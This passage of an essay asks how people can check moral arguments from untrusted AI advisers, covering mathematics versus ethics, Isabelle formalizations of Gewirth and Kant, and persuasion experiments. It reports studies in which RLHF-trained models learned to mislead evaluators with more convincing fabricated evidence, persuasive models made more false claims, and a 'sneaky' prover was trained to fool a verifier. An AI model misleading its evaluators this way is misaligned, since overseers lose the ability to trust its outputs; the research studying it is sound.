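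People often reason about ethics in a similar way, adjusting general principles and judgements about cases until the two fit together, a method called *reflective equilibrium*. Mathematicians can also reject a premise to avoid a conclusion. The axiom of choice, on which Alpöge's Lean proof depends, implies that a solid ball could in theory be split into a few pieces and reassembled as two balls of the original size. Someone who finds this unbelievable can reject the axiom.

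Some experts have rejected even more basic principles. Hermann Weyl denied one that underlies calculus, and Edward Nelson denied that every natural number has a successor. According to Clarke-Doane, very few mathematicians have a serious view about which axioms are true, but those who do are notorious for disagreeing.

A reader commenting on Leiter Reports (2015), a philosophy blog, replies that mathematicians agree on an enormous number of results and moral philosophers on very few. Clarke-Doane could answer that mathematicians mostly agree about what follows from the axioms, not about whether the axioms are true. That seems correct, but a weak verifier needs only agreement about what follows to check a proof. A person who rejects the axiom of choice can still run the kernel and accept that the theorem follows from the axiom.

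People can also write ethical theories in a proof assistant and check what follows from them. But in ethics, knowing what follows from a theory is often not enough. Euclid's parallel postulate states, in effect, that through any point outside a line there is exactly one parallel to it. Mathematicians also study geometries in which this is false, and don't have to choose between them. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, argues that disputes over the axiom of choice can be treated the same way, whereas practical questions demand a single answer. Jonas (2019), in *Mathematical and moral disagreement*, also argues that accepting several kinds of mathematics makes disputes over axioms less troubling, and that ethical disputes can't be eased in the same way. For example, a hospital board that sees merit in two theories of fairness still has to choose between them if they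 recommend different ways to spend the same money.

Mathematics also has a partial check on its axioms, because anyone can test some of their consequences by calculation. If a computer found whole numbers that violated Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians would know that either the proof or an axiom was wrong. Engineers also use mathematics to build things that visibly work, so it isn't an island in Nguyen's sense. These checks do little to settle whether the most abstract axioms are true, so Clarke-Doane's comparison remains a serious challenge to anyone who thinks that the foundations of mathematics are certain and those of ethics aren't. But Gill argues in *Morality is not like mathematics* that such comparisons fail to establish important similarities between the two subjects.

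The main difference between checking an untrusted prover's proof and checking a moral argument is who chooses the premises. Lean users can list the axioms behind any proof, so they will notice if a prover has added one. Whoever makes a moral argument usually chooses its premises, and there is no standard list to compare them with.

### If moral truth depends on people, or doesn't exist

The problem is hardest if *moral realism* is true, meaning that moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. Everyone could then be wrong about a moral question, including those who have thought about it most carefully. Realism also raises a puzzle, which McGrath explores in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). If there are objective moral facts, some people should be better at finding them, and trusting those people should seem as normal as trusting physicists, but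 it usually seems odd. McGrath thinks that such deference is fine in principle, but that moral experts are unusually hard to identify. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* offers a different explanation, that moral deference seems suspicious in the same way as deference to an equal.

According to *constructivism*, moral truth is the outcome of some procedure of reasoning, such as what people would accept after careful reflection. On that version, we could in principle check a moral conclusion by letting people reflect and seeing whether they accept it. McGrath notes that some people would carry out the procedure better than others, so there could still be experts. But real people never finish reflecting, and a persuasive arguer can influence them along the way. Someone would have to decide which changes of mind came from good reflection and which from manipulation, and if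 that takes moral judgement, the check isn't independent.

Other philosophers hold that there are no moral truths. Some of them think moral statements express attitudes or plans. If there are no moral truths, being persuaded of a moral conclusion can't be evidence that it is true, and a likelihood ratio for its truth is meaningless. The board would still have to decide what to do, and it would presumably not want its adviser to trick it into a plan it would abandon if it knew how it had been persuaded. Anti-realists therefore still have a use for checks on persuasion, but those checks would have to test something other than truth, such as whether the board would stand by its decision once it was better informed.

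### Taking an expert's word for it

If the board somehow knew that its adviser was reliable, it could accept the adviser's conclusions without hearing any arguments, and so avoid being misled by a clever one. Philosophers disagree about whether people should form moral beliefs this way.

Alison Hills argues that moral understanding matters as well as true belief. To understand why an action is wrong, a person has to grasp the reasons and be able to explain them and apply them to new cases. McGrath describes a man who stops eating meat only because his wife tells him that it is immoral, although it seems fine to him. Even if his wife is right, he can't explain why, and he would have to ask her about leather shoes too. According to Mintz-Woo, Hills also claims that people who act only on someone else's word about what is right don't get full moral credit for it.

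McGrath defends the opposite view, that people can gain moral knowledge from others just as they gain knowledge of physics. One objection is that knowing right from wrong involves caring about it, and nobody can start to care just by being told. McGrath replies that someone who comes to believe they owe a friend more respect will normally start to care and act differently as a result, however they acquired the belief.

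There is also a moral case for deferring. Lohmar argues that it would be irresponsible to ignore what moral experts believe, and that people should at least think again when an expert disagrees with them. If the board is right 60% of the time and the adviser 90%, a board that relies on its own judgement will make four wrong decisions in ten instead of one. The extra mistakes harm patients, who may not care how well the board understood its reasons.

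Hills's view partly allows for this, since a board could defer in an emergency and try to understand the reasons later. But the board would have to rely on the adviser's explanation to understand them, and a convincing explanation of a false conclusion can feel exactly like understanding.

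## How well do people judge arguments they cannot verify?

People often fail to notice when a convincing conversation partner is telling them falsehoods. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied about 16,000 text conversations, in most of which an AI model or a person argued for a political position. Listeners then rated how much they had learned and whether their partner had "lied or made things up". Their sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones, and the share of false claims had almost no relationship with suspicion of lying (a correlation of 0.05).

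### Persuasive claims and accurate claims

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, examined what makes an AI model persuasive. In the study, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with language models that argued for positions on 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group. Some models were simply told to be as persuasive as possible, while others were given a strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values. Giving facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction.

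The researchers then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. They used a language model with web search, whose scores closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the instruction to use facts made the most persuasive models less accurate:

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims with other instructions |
|---|---|---|
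| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The falsehoods probably weren't what persuaded people, because when the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A likelier explanation is that models get more wrong when they make more claims. In the set-ups the researchers estimated to be the most persuasive, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% were false. The average was under six claims, with 16% false. A listener in the most persuasive set-ups therefore heard six or seven false claims instead of about one.

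The 2026 experiments set AI models against skilled people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved listeners 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI models moved listeners 4.6 points further than the debaters did. The AI models replied within a second, averaging 294 words, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made an AI model write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its lead disappeared, but the debaters had also been coached by then.

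Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. A correlation between 13 averages can't prove that making more claims persuades people more. But the slowed-down AI model made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and persuaded people less, which supports the idea.

A model can be both accurate and persuasive. Some of the models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less so. But listeners gain little from this if they can't tell which kind they are talking to. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They hadn't necessarily found the errors, since people may forget good arguments as quickly as bad ones.

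### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Fact-checkers can test the claims in a political argument, but nobody can look up whether its conclusion is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known answers to study reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models. In this method, people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to give answers with high predicted ratings.

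In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had the passage and three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the model was right.

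The evaluators also approved more of the wrong answers. The table shows how many, and the highest likelihood ratio that their approval could have had as evidence of a correct answer:

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after training | Highest likelihood ratio, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 2.4 → 1.5 |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% → 70.2% | 2.1 → 1.4 |
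| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 3.4 → 2.1 |

These ratios hold only if the evaluators approved every correct answer, so the real ones were probably lower. Even a ratio of 1.5 would raise a person's confidence that an answer is right only from 50% to 60%.

Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it made up was more convincing. The programming result is less surprising, because the model had no reason to learn to pass the harder tests. To imitate hurried evaluators, the researchers rewarded it only for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. When they rewarded correctness instead, the model was right more often, and its mistakes misled people far less.

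These models had seven billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and the evaluators had little time. Automatic verifiers, now common in training, avoid this problem where they exist. But later evidence from larger models suggests that the problem remains when the reward comes from human reactions. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds most, and used it to choose among other models' replies. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

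The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, while its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI had changed the model's training in ways that outsiders couldn't see, so the cause is uncertain.

### Training a model to be easy to check

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) rewarded a strong model for writing solutions that a much weaker model could check. They gave the strong model maths problems for schoolchildren. Every problem had a known numerical answer, so a program could mark the model's answers.

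Rewarding only right answers made the model accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who checked them worked more slowly and made more mistakes.

The researchers therefore set up a game with several rounds. In each round, the verifier, a model trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Then the prover plays one of two roles, chosen at random. In the *helpful* role, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the *sneaky* role, for wrong ones that do. In the next round, a new verifier trains on examples that include these solutions, so it can learn to spot the tricks that fooled the last one.

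The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, and the helpful prover solved more problems. To see whether people benefited too, the researchers gave the helpful prover's solutions to 75 human checkers, who had 45 seconds for each one and no calculator. The checkers' accuracy rose as training went on. By the end, they could judge these solutions as well as those of the original model, which had solved far fewer problems. But the helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers, a loss of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

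This is good evidence that people can learn more from a prover that aims for correct answers, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. Soundness also requires people to catch a dishonest prover. The only evidence on whether they can is a pilot with ten checkers, whose accuracy fell as the sneaky prover improved. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that the pilot may be flawed. If the decline was real, one likely reason is that the checkers, unlike the verifier, got no new training after each round of tricks.

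The verifier's improvement doesn't prove that it is sound either, because the researchers tried three kinds of attack on it, and a better attacker might succeed where those failed. When they rewarded a prover only for convincing a weak verifier, it often learned to do so with answers that were wrong more than 80% of the time.

Hammond and Adam-Day's verifiers could also question the prover, but they too learned from problems with known answers. A moral version of the game would need someone to tell the sneaky prover when its conclusion was false.

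### How moral advice changes people's answers

Researchers can't count moral errors directly because they have no independent check on moral conclusions. But they can measure whether people agree with advice, whether people change their minds, and whether people's answers stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. From these measurements, researchers can infer that some people must be wrong.

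Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five others. Everyone first read advice written by ChatGPT, but the researchers told some people that it came from a "moral advisor". The advice was either for or against pushing, and the researchers removed the supporting argument for about half of the participants. The table shows how many people then thought that pushing was right:

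| Source and form of the advice | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without an argument | 78% | 19% |

In the first row, the two groups differ by 43 percentage points. Since the only planned difference was the advice, at least about 43% of people would have approved of pushing after one piece of advice but not after the other. If the question has a right answer, each of these people would be wrong in one of the two cases. They may not have been foolish to listen to an adviser, but ChatGPT had given both answers to essentially the same question, so its advice was a poor guide to the truth.

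The arguments made no detectable difference. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found much the same with everyday decisions, so the result may not be peculiar to one famous puzzle. In one of these decisions, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns that a stranger would pay $300.

In the first study, 189 people read advice that supposedly came from ChatGPT or from a philosopher with a doctorate. They rated the philosopher as more reliable, but both had about the same influence. In the second, 490 people first asked a chatbot for advice about other problems. One version gave useful advice, and the other gave absurd advice, such as dealing with lazy teammates through interpretive dance and potted plants. People rated the absurd chatbot very badly, but when it later gave sensible-sounding moral advice, they followed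 it as readily as the useful chatbot's advice.

The third study, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for choosing the selfish option. A recommendation followed only by a restatement of the situation moved people about seven points towards that option on a 100-point scale, and good reasons moved them no further. Absurd reasons, such as that an underpriced laptop might feel unappreciated, moved them about seven points away from it, which the researchers hadn't predicted.

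Landes and colleagues conclude that people accept moral advice if it seems good enough and reject it if something about it is obviously wrong. A skilled arguer can easily avoid saying anything obviously wrong. Against such an arguer, the simple model of honesty supports giving an argument no more weight than the arguer's word. But people in the second study also ignored what they had learned about how much to trust the adviser.

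Reasons may matter more in longer exchanges. Conversations in the 2026 political experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and persuaders who made more claims had more influence. The advice that Landes and colleagues used was only four sentences long.

It is less clear how long changes in moral judgement last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above five and for strictness if it was below. The high ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.1, and the low ones rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Both changes were still present two weeks later.

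However, the chatbot nearly always pushed people towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this drift as the explanation. But their comparison ratings averaged about 5.4 at the start, so upward and downward drift could have cancelled out in that average. A larger study with the direction of persuasion chosen at random would be more convincing.

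### Whose moral advice seems better?

People are wary of AI moral advice in principle. Myers and Everett found in four studies with 2,604 people that participants trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones. But people often prefer AI answers when they read them. *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which people found AI answers to moral dilemmas more virtuous and trustworthy than human ones. Landes and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Dillion and colleagues in which people rated a language model's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's.

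These ratings show which advice people like, and they may like it for reasons unrelated to its moral quality. The Psychologist notes that people in one such comparison easily identified the AI answers, perhaps by their structure, wording and length. Readers might simply prefer long, orderly answers. Wen and colleagues' evaluators also approved more of the model's answers after its training, although it was not correct more often. The researchers could tell only by comparing the answers with an answer key, which nobody can do for moral advice.

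### Are philosophers' judgements steadier?

If training makes moral philosophers more reliable, as Lohmar argues, irrelevant details should influence them less than they influence other people. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested this by changing the order in which people read hypothetical cases. Some cases concerned the doctrine of double effect, the principle that causing harm as a side effect can be permissible when causing it as a means to an end is not. Order affected the judgements of professional philosophers about as much as those of two comparison groups. The order of the cases doesn't affect which answers are right, so anyone whose answer depends on it must be wrong in at least one order.

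Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, found that stopping to think did not make philosophers' judgments less susceptible to the order of the cases or their wording, such as whether the same outcome was described as lives saved or lives lost. The study made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of each case and other ways of describing it. It compared hundreds of academics with graduate degrees in philosophy or in other fields, and the philosophers were no less susceptible, according to Schwitzgebel's *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects* (2014). Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021) reports that later work has confirmed the findings about order.

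These experiments used difficult puzzles, so they don't show that philosophers are unreliable about easier questions. Consistent answers wouldn't have proved the philosophers right either, because someone who had never doubted that women should be barred from voting would give the same answer whatever order the questions came in.

The 2012 study also found that the order of the cases strongly influenced which general moral principles the philosophers accepted afterwards. This is a more serious problem for anyone judging an argument, because arguments often use such principles as premises. An arguer who chooses which cases to present first could make a premise seem right even to experts, without saying anything false.

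## How much of a moral argument can a proof assistant check?

A proof assistant makes it harder to hide a premise, because its kernel rejects any proof that relies on one the arguer hasn't stated. Several researchers have tried checking real moral arguments this way, mostly in Isabelle.

### From acting to having rights

The most ambitious attempt concerns an argument that the American philosopher Alan Gewirth published in 1978. Gewirth wanted to show that people who act for purposes contradict themselves unless they accept that everyone who does so has rights to freedom and well-being. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

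1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good. "Good" only means worth achieving here, and a burglar regards burglary as good in this sense.
2. I can't achieve any purpose without freedom and well-being, so I must regard them as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore have them, and other people should not interfere with my having them.
4. To hold this is to claim a right to them.
5. My only ground for the claim is that I am an agent with purposes. Every other agent has the same ground, so I must accept that all agents have the right.

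Gewirth calls the resulting rule the *Principle of Generic Consistency*. It requires agents to respect their own rights to freedom and well-being and those of the people their actions affect.

The conclusion is only that every rational agent must *accept* that all agents have these rights. But if the argument worked, an untrusted arguer could use it on anybody, because anyone who disputes it is already acting for a purpose. Few philosophers think it works. Even Beyleveld, who has defended Gewirth at book length, admits in *The Principle of Generic Consistency as the Supreme Principle of Human Rights* (2011) that the claim has met "widespread scepticism". An obvious place to look for a gap is between steps 2 and 4, since needing something doesn't normally give a person a right to it.

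### Choosing a logic for "ought"

Before a computer can check such an argument, it needs rules for reasoning with "ought", and logicians have proposed many. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) uses an example from data protection to show that the most obvious rules can fail badly. A company ought to process personal data lawfully. It ought to keep data it has processed lawfully and erase data it has processed unlawfully. But it has processed Peter's data unlawfully.

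In standard deontic logic, the usual textbook system, the first two rules imply that the company ought to keep Peter's data, while the third implies that it ought to erase them. The system treats this as a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, so the software derived an obligation to kill Mary, even though none of the rules mention her.

A *dyadic* deontic logic avoids this by attaching a condition to each obligation, as in "the company ought to erase the data, given that it processed them unlawfully". Obligations that apply after a violation then no longer contradict those that apply when there is none. When Benzmüller and colleagues switched to a logic of this kind, the obligation to kill Mary no longer followed.

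The LogiKEy framework has three layers. The bottom layer is a logic, the middle layer is an ethical or legal theory written in that logic, and the top layer is an application, such as a smart home that has to handle its owner's data properly. If a test produces an absurd result, users can revise any layer, including the logic. This is convenient for research, but it also lets an untrusted arguer choose the logic.

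### Gewirth in Isabelle

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, encoded the argument in Isabelle. They combined a dyadic logic by José Carmo and Andrew Jones with David Kaplan's logic of words such as "I" and "now", because Gewirth argues from the agent's point of view. In Kaplan's logic, a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anyone utters it, as "I am here now" is. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, report that a standard laptop can check the finished proof in under a second.

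Gewirth's stated premises weren't enough to complete the proof. The annotated source file, *Theory GewirthArgument*, explains what Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added. These are the main additions:

| Added premise | What it does in the proof | Who might reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who is an agent from one point of view is an agent from every point of view | Lets agents recognise one another | Someone who thinks a person could have existed without being an agent |
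| If something is possible, it ought to be so, given that it is necessarily good for some agent | Leads from goods to obligations | Someone who thinks that needs alone create no obligations |
| If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible | Leads from having freedom and well-being to being able to have them | Probably few people, though it goes beyond "ought implies can" |
| Something is impossible exactly when somebody is interfering with it | Leads from what ought to be possible to what others ought not to do | Someone who thinks illness or bad weather can also make things impossible |

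The premise about interference is the easiest to dispute. It says that an agent can't have freedom if and only if somebody is successfully interfering with that freedom. It is reasonable to say that interference takes away freedom, but the premise also implies that if a stroke leaves a person unable to act, somebody is interfering with them. The proof needs this premise to get from an agent's need, "it ought to be possible for me to have freedom and well-being", to a duty on other people, "nobody ought to interfere with my having them".

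The change is hard to notice because the logic's "ought" applies to situations and doesn't record whose duty it is. For future work, Benzmüller and colleagues suggest trying logics that track agency.

Formalizing the argument has succeeded so far in turning a vague suspicion that Gewirth skipped something between needs and rights into a dispute about two short formulas. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the issues they found and fixed in Gewirth's argument as minor, but the premises about goods and interference seem central to it.

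### A valid proof with the wrong premises

The published proof also has a fault that Isabelle couldn't detect. It assumes that I act for a purpose and derives that my purpose is good, but never uses either statement again. The right to freedom and well-being therefore follows for every individual in the theory, agent or not, although Gewirth based the right entirely on agency.

The cause is the added premise about necessary goods. In Carmo and Jones's logic, a thing can be obligatory under a condition only if both hold in some possible situation. The premise says that anything possible is obligatory under the condition that it is necessarily good for the agent. So anything possible must be necessarily good in some situation. But the formal version of "necessarily good" doesn't vary between situations, so anything possible is necessarily good in all of them.

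As written, the premise therefore implies that anything possible is necessarily good for everyone. Under the theory, an agent could lack freedom and well-being, so lacking them is necessarily good too. The steps that prove agents ought to have freedom and well-being then also prove that they ought not to have them.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller checked that their axioms were consistent. Isabelle's model finder found an imaginary case, with one individual and two possible situations, in which all the axioms were true. But this doesn't rule out conflicting obligations, because in Carmo and Jones's logic "this ought to be so" and "this ought not to be so" can both be true without a contradiction. The kernel's check was also correct, since the theorem does follow from the axioms.

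Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, propose to base the safety of advanced AI on this theorem. They argue that the values humans give an AI may fade while its rationality can only increase, so its ethics should depend on its rationality. They acknowledge that much of this is still a research plan. The proof would constrain a perfectly rational AI only if the AI accepted the premises, and the AI could also derive the opposite obligation from the published premises.

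### Lies, jokes and Kant

Lavanya Singh's Harvard bachelor's thesis, *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), adds about 100 lines to an existing Isabelle encoding of Carmo and Jones's logic. The main addition is Immanuel Kant's *Formula of Universal Law*, under which people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Singh uses Christine Korsgaard's reading, on which a principle is wrong if it would defeat its own purpose once everyone adopted it. For example, if everyone who needed money made false promises to repay loans, lenders would stop lending and the false promises would achieve nothing.

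A principle of this kind, or *maxim*, consists of the circumstances, the act and the goal. To get a verdict on lying, Singh has to add a definition and an assumption. The definition is that a lie is a statement the speaker knows to be false, made with a goal that requires someone to believe it. The assumption is that if everyone told the same lie, nobody would believe it. The goal would then fail, so lying is wrong. Joking is not ruled out, because a joke can amuse people who don't believe it.

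Singh considers both inputs uncontroversial, but nearly all the disagreement is about them. Most adults in some countries tell small children that Father Christmas exists, and most of the children believe it, so trust can survive a very common lie. The definition also treats a lie that comforts a dying patient the same as one that cheats a customer. Someone who thinks the lie to the patient is kind will want to change the definition, and no proof can show that they shouldn't.

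The wording of the maxim matters just as much, because whoever words it can sometimes choose the verdict. If a man called John Doe adopts the maxim of lying for money whenever his name is John Doe, the maxim passes the test, presumably because so few people have that name that trust would survive. Singh discusses this example and accepts that the system needs some way to identify which circumstances are morally relevant. In another case, a murderer comes to the door and asks where his victim is. Korsgaard argues that the murderer must be hiding his intentions, so the maxim is really one of lying to a liar, which is permissible under Singh's system.

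The machine-checked proof about lying, however, uses neither the definition nor the assumption about trust. It cites only the general set-up, mainly the requirement that the maxim be *well-formed*. Singh introduced this requirement to exclude pointless maxims whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast".

The formula is much stricter. In every possible situation, the circumstances must imply neither the goal nor the act. In ordinary logic, one statement fails to imply another only when the first is true and the second is false. So a maxim counts as well-formed only if, in every possible situation, the circumstances hold, the goal fails and the agent doesn't perform the act. The statement that such a maxim would fail if everyone followed it is then true only because nobody can follow it, just as the "theorem"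 about Fermat's equation was true only because it applied to no numbers.

Every well-formed maxim is therefore prohibited, whether it is about cheating a customer or helping a stranger. The proof that joking is permissible can be valid only if its assumptions contradict the rest of the theory.

Singh also tested whether the system has eight properties that a Kantian theory should have, and it passed every test. Three of the tests check whether it can prohibit acts of a certain kind, but none checks whether it permits harmless acts.

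The faults in both projects may have been easy to miss because each project produced the verdict its authors expected. Mathematics papers have a similar problem when the Lean code proves the theorem by a different route from the written argument. *AIProver* (2026) describes a system that translates mathematical research into Lean. Lean checks that the code is correct and leaves nothing unproved, and a separate judge checks that the formal version is faithful to the original, which includes following the same strategy without new assumptions.

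### Three claims that can't all be true

Ethics is most like mathematics in its *impossibility theorems*, which show that several attractive claims can't all be true together. A famous example comes from Derek Parfit, who studied how to compare populations of different sizes. Suppose that a welfare level above 0 means a life worth living, and compare three worlds:

| World | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
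|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at level 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| A+ | 100 at level 100 and 100 at level 10 | 11,000 | 55 |
| B | 200 at level 60 | 12,000 | 60 |

Many people find all of these claims plausible:

- A+ is at least as good as A, because the original 100 people lose nothing and the others have lives worth living.
- B is better than A+, because the same number of people have a higher total and average, and share it equally.
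- B is worse than A, because people's lives are so much less good.

Someone who denies the last claim can repeat the same two steps from B. Adding 200 people at level 10 and then evening out the levels could give 400 people at level 40. If the added lives get steadily worse, the process ends with an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit called the claim that such a world would be better than A the *repugnant conclusion*.

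"Better than" is *transitive* if, whenever one world is better than a second and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is also better than the third. B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, so by transitivity B is better than A. But according to the last claim, B is worse than A, so the three claims can't all be true if "better than" is transitive.

*Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL* (Parent and Benzmüller, 2023) formalizes the three claims in Isabelle. Isabelle's automated provers found the contradiction between the claims and transitivity, and its model finder showed that the claims are consistent without transitivity.

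People can safely accept this result from an untrusted prover. It shows that at least one of four claims is false, but not which one. Someone who cares only about total welfare will say that B is better than A after all. Someone who cares only about the average will say that A+ is worse than A. Others may deny that B is better than A+, because each of the original 100 people is 40 points worse off in B. The philosopher Larry Temkin and others have suggested giving up transitivity.

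The theorem also limits how confident anyone can be in the four claims together. At least one of them must be false, so their probabilities can add up to at most 300%. Someone who was 90% sure of each has a total of 360% and must lower it by at least 60 percentage points. An arguer who wants people to accept the repugnant conclusion will naturally suggest taking all 60 points from the claim that B is worse than A.

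Parent and Benzmüller used the software to explore less drastic options. One is to weaken transitivity so that it forbids only cycles in which every step is an improvement. All three claims can then be true if A and A+ are exactly equally good.

Another option is to require transitivity only for "strictly better". This doesn't help if we apply it directly to the three worlds. A would be better than B, and B better than A+, so A would be better than A+, which the first claim denies. But it does help in Parent and Benzmüller's encoding, under two of the three definitions of obligation they tried. They apply the requirement to more detailed possible situations and then use those to define which population is better. Whether this option avoids the paradox therefore depends on a choice about how to encode it, which most readers of the ordinary argument would never know about. Parent and Benzmüller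 leave it to philosophers to decide whether their encoding makes the repugnant conclusion more or less attractive.

### Asking Claude for new theorems

In a small trial in 2026, a writer on ethics asked Claude in three sessions to come up with new impossibility proofs. The writer checked the results only briefly but had a clear opinion of each.

The first proof builds on a theorem by Gustaf Arrhenius, who showed that every theory of population ethics has at least one counterintuitive implication. Claude argued that people can't avoid such implications by being uncertain which theory is right. The writer found the result somewhat interesting but fairly obvious.

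The second was about value systems that try both to maximise welfare and to reduce the most serious complaints any individual has. According to Claude, such a system either violates transitivity or reduces to a single scale. The writer called this uninteresting because it followed from Claude's definition of reducing complaints alone, which made the part about welfare irrelevant.

In the third, Claude listed five reasonable requirements for a well-behaved AI agent and proved that no agent can meet them all. This result was also uninteresting, because it was a trivial special case of Amartya Sen's 1970 theorem about conflicts between individual liberty and what everyone prefers.

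A reader then noticed that the first proof introduced an axiom it never used, and that one of Claude's formal axioms contained "e.g.", where Lean or Isabelle would have required an exact condition. But sloppiness was only part of the problem. The best-known proofs of this kind are no harder than undergraduate mathematics, so the mathematics shouldn't be the main obstacle. It is harder to find axioms that people care about and that have unexpected consequences, and people have to judge whether a model has found them.

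### What "ought", "freedom" and "harm" mean

People who understand the definition of a prime number agree that 7 is prime and 9 isn't. If somebody writes the definition wrongly in Lean, it will soon misclassify some familiar number. Moral words have some clear cases too, but people disagree about the cases that matter most, so we have much less to test a definition against.

Suppose the hospital's adviser offers a formal proof with the premise that a hospital must never harm patients in its care. If the proof defines "harm" to include withdrawing a treatment, the premise forbids the board to stop buying the drug for dying patients, but not if withdrawal counts only as failing to help them. Choosing the definition more or less decides the case, and the board might not notice that choice in the middle of a long file.

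A definition can also have the opposite problem and leave out too much. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gewirth's idea of freedom excludes violence, deception and addiction, while well-being ranges from food and health to education and self-esteem. In Isabelle, "freedom and well-being" is a single undefined symbol. The theory assumes only that every purpose requires it, that everyone could have it and that everyone could lack it. A supply of oxygen seems to fit these assumptions equally well, and the kernel would accept the same proof of a right to oxygen.

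"Ought" has no settled formal meaning either, as the obligation to kill Mary showed. Singh says that translating an ethical theory faithfully into code is technically and philosophically challenging, and the formula for well-formed maxims supports this.

Still, there is a good case for formalising moral arguments. Readers of Gewirth's book could easily miss the step from what an agent needs to what others must not do, because the word "must" fits both. A proof assistant requires a separate premise to connect the two, so people can see the change of meaning and object to it.

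Software can also find contradictions that people have missed. Parent and Benzmüller mention Gödel's argument for the existence of God. In 2013, an automated prover found that its axioms were inconsistent, which nobody had noticed before.

The faults in the two Isabelle projects also show a strength of the method. Fuenmayor, Benzmüller and Singh published every axiom in an exact form, so a reader can trace each fault to a single formula and try to repair it. Philosophers have debated Gewirth's original argument for decades without agreeing on whether or where it fails. Users of such a theory can also test it by trying to prove things that ought to be false. Tests of whether agents ought to lack freedom, or whether helping a stranger is prohibited, could have exposed both faults in Isabelle.

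## Which tests short of proof can a moral argument be put through?

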